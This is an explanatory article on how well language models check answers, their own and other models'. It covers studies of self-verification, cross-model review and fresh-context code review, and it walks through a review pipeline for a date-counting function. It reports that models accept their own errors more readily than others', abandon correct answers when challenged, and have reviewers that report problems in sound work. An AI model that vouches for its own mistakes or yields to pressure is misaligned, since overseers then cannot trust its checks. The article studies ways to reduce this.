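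In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six open models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh context, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the researchers found that every model was more likely to accept its own errors than the others', with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those odds, a model that accepted half of the others' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

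So hiding the author in a fresh context doesn't make a model impartial. Favouritism isn't necessarily the reason, because a model's own errors are all on questions it got wrong, while other models' errors include some on questions it can answer. When the models answered again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases.

When the check was whether that second attempt agreed with the original answer, models accepted about 90% of wrong answers, averaged over the five sets of questions, compared with about 73% when they were simply asked to judge them. Jin and colleagues got better results by using the new attempt only to find something specific to look for. For example, if the original answer places an abnormality on the left and the new one places it on the right, the model looks at the image again, with both answers hidden,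 and reports the side. It then compares this observation with the two answers. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to about 40%, but balanced accuracy rose only from 55.5% to 61.2%, where guessing gives 50%.

A checker that makes different mistakes from the answering model is useful only if it is also good enough at the task. In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026), researchers took a vote among several answers from one model to each maths problem, then added one more vote. On 59 problems where the vote was close, adding a different model's verdict raised accuracy by 24.2 points, while adding another answer from the same model did not raise it. When the two models swapped roles, the new checker's verdict lowered accuracy by 11.2 points.

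A second model's size and family both seem to affect how well it can check answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) used a second model's activations to detect errors that Qwen2.5-7B consistently repeated. Among second models of the same size, one from a different series than Qwen2.5-7B worked better, and within a series, larger models worked better. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-checking gave a useful confidence signal for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters but not for a DeepSeek model of similar size.

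### What developers recommend, and what hiding costs

In its *best practices* guide to Claude Code, Anthropic recommends reviewing code in a fresh context because Claude "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". The reviewer sees the changes and the criteria for judging them, but not the reasoning behind the changes. Anthropic also tells developers to provide something the model can run, such as a set of tests. The guide presents no experiment that measures the bias.

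Removing the history can also remove facts the reviewer needs. OpenAI gives the example of renaming a field in a program's responses. The change looks like routine tidying, but it can break other programs that rely on the old name. An experienced colleague may know this, but an agent new to the project probably won't. OpenAI therefore suggests keeping such knowledge in written rules that the reviewer reads.

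The company's own trial supports giving reviewers more than the changed lines. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run code. That access lets the reviewer find out what the code does. Song's trial instead added the original prompt, which describes what someone wanted, and found no benefit.

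OpenAI's code writer and trained reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. The reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in code written by people than in code written by the model. It could be missing the same mistakes the writer misses, but people and models may also make different kinds of mistakes, and the known bugs were only those an earlier reviewer had found. Developers changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by the model, so the review was useful for both.

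A check by the same model can add information even though the model's weights haven't changed. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), disagreements between several attempts show the model where to look, and it can run targeted calculations or source lookups that the original attempts left out.

### A pipeline step by step

Suppose a developer asks for a Python function that counts the working days between two dates, including both ends. Python numbers the days of the week from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The draft skips only days numbered 6 or higher, so it counts Saturdays as working days. Song inserted this error into one of the test programs. The table lists suggested inputs for each stage.

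| Stage | Show | Hide |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The request, the project and everything the user has decided | Nothing relevant |
| Write tests | The requirements and the user's decisions | The draft |
| Review | The code, the requirements, the user's decisions, the project and tools | The drafter's reasoning, its stated confidence and who wrote the code |
| Revise | The code, the requirements and each finding with its evidence | Findings without evidence |

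The drafting model needs the full context, since hiding any of it only makes mistakes more likely. Along with the code, it should pass on a list that separates what the user asked for and decided from what the model assumed. Otherwise, a later stage may treat an assumption as an instruction, as agents do with their own notes.

There are two working days from a Friday to the following Monday, but the draft code returns three. A test that checks for two will fail however confident the model is, so bias doesn't matter for that error. But if the model writes the test after reading its own code, it may copy the mistake and check for three. Anthropic suggests having one session write the tests and another write code to pass them. Both sessions might still misunderstand the request in the same way, so the developer should check a few expected results by hand.

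For anything the tests don't cover, a fresh session reviews the code. It can borrow from Chain-of-Verification by answering some questions before it reads the code. "Which numbers does Python give Saturday and Sunday?" is better than "Is it right to skip days numbered 6 or higher?", because the second suggests an answer. Once the reviewer has written down 5 and 6, it can read the code and see that the condition is wrong. If the project is important enough, a capable model from another family can do a second review.

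This is also where lost context does the most harm. If the user mentioned early on that the company works on Saturdays, the draft is right, but a reviewer that hasn't seen that remark will report an error. The list of decisions prevents this. The drafter's reasoning is harder to handle because it sometimes contains evidence, such as the result of an hour of experiments. The reviewer should receive that evidence in a form it can check, such as the command and its output, without the drafter's conclusion that everything works.

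The reviser should treat the reviewer's findings as claims to test. In Song's trial, more than two thirds of the problems that the fresh reviewers reported matched no inserted error, and Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work. Models also tend to give up right answers when someone challenges them. Requiring a failing test, a source or a specific line of code for each finding protects against both problems. The original session can often make the revision, since it knows the constraints and its code is hard to defend against a failing test.

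More rounds don't make up for a poor check. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, medical models revised their answers over five rounds. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% when the models used their own ordinary verdicts, but ended at 41.3% when they used the more specific visual check. The better check prevented the decline but produced almost no net improvement. A developer should keep the earlier version unless the new one passes a test that the old one failed. No such test exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so the review can only check facts against sources, and a person still has to judge the rest.
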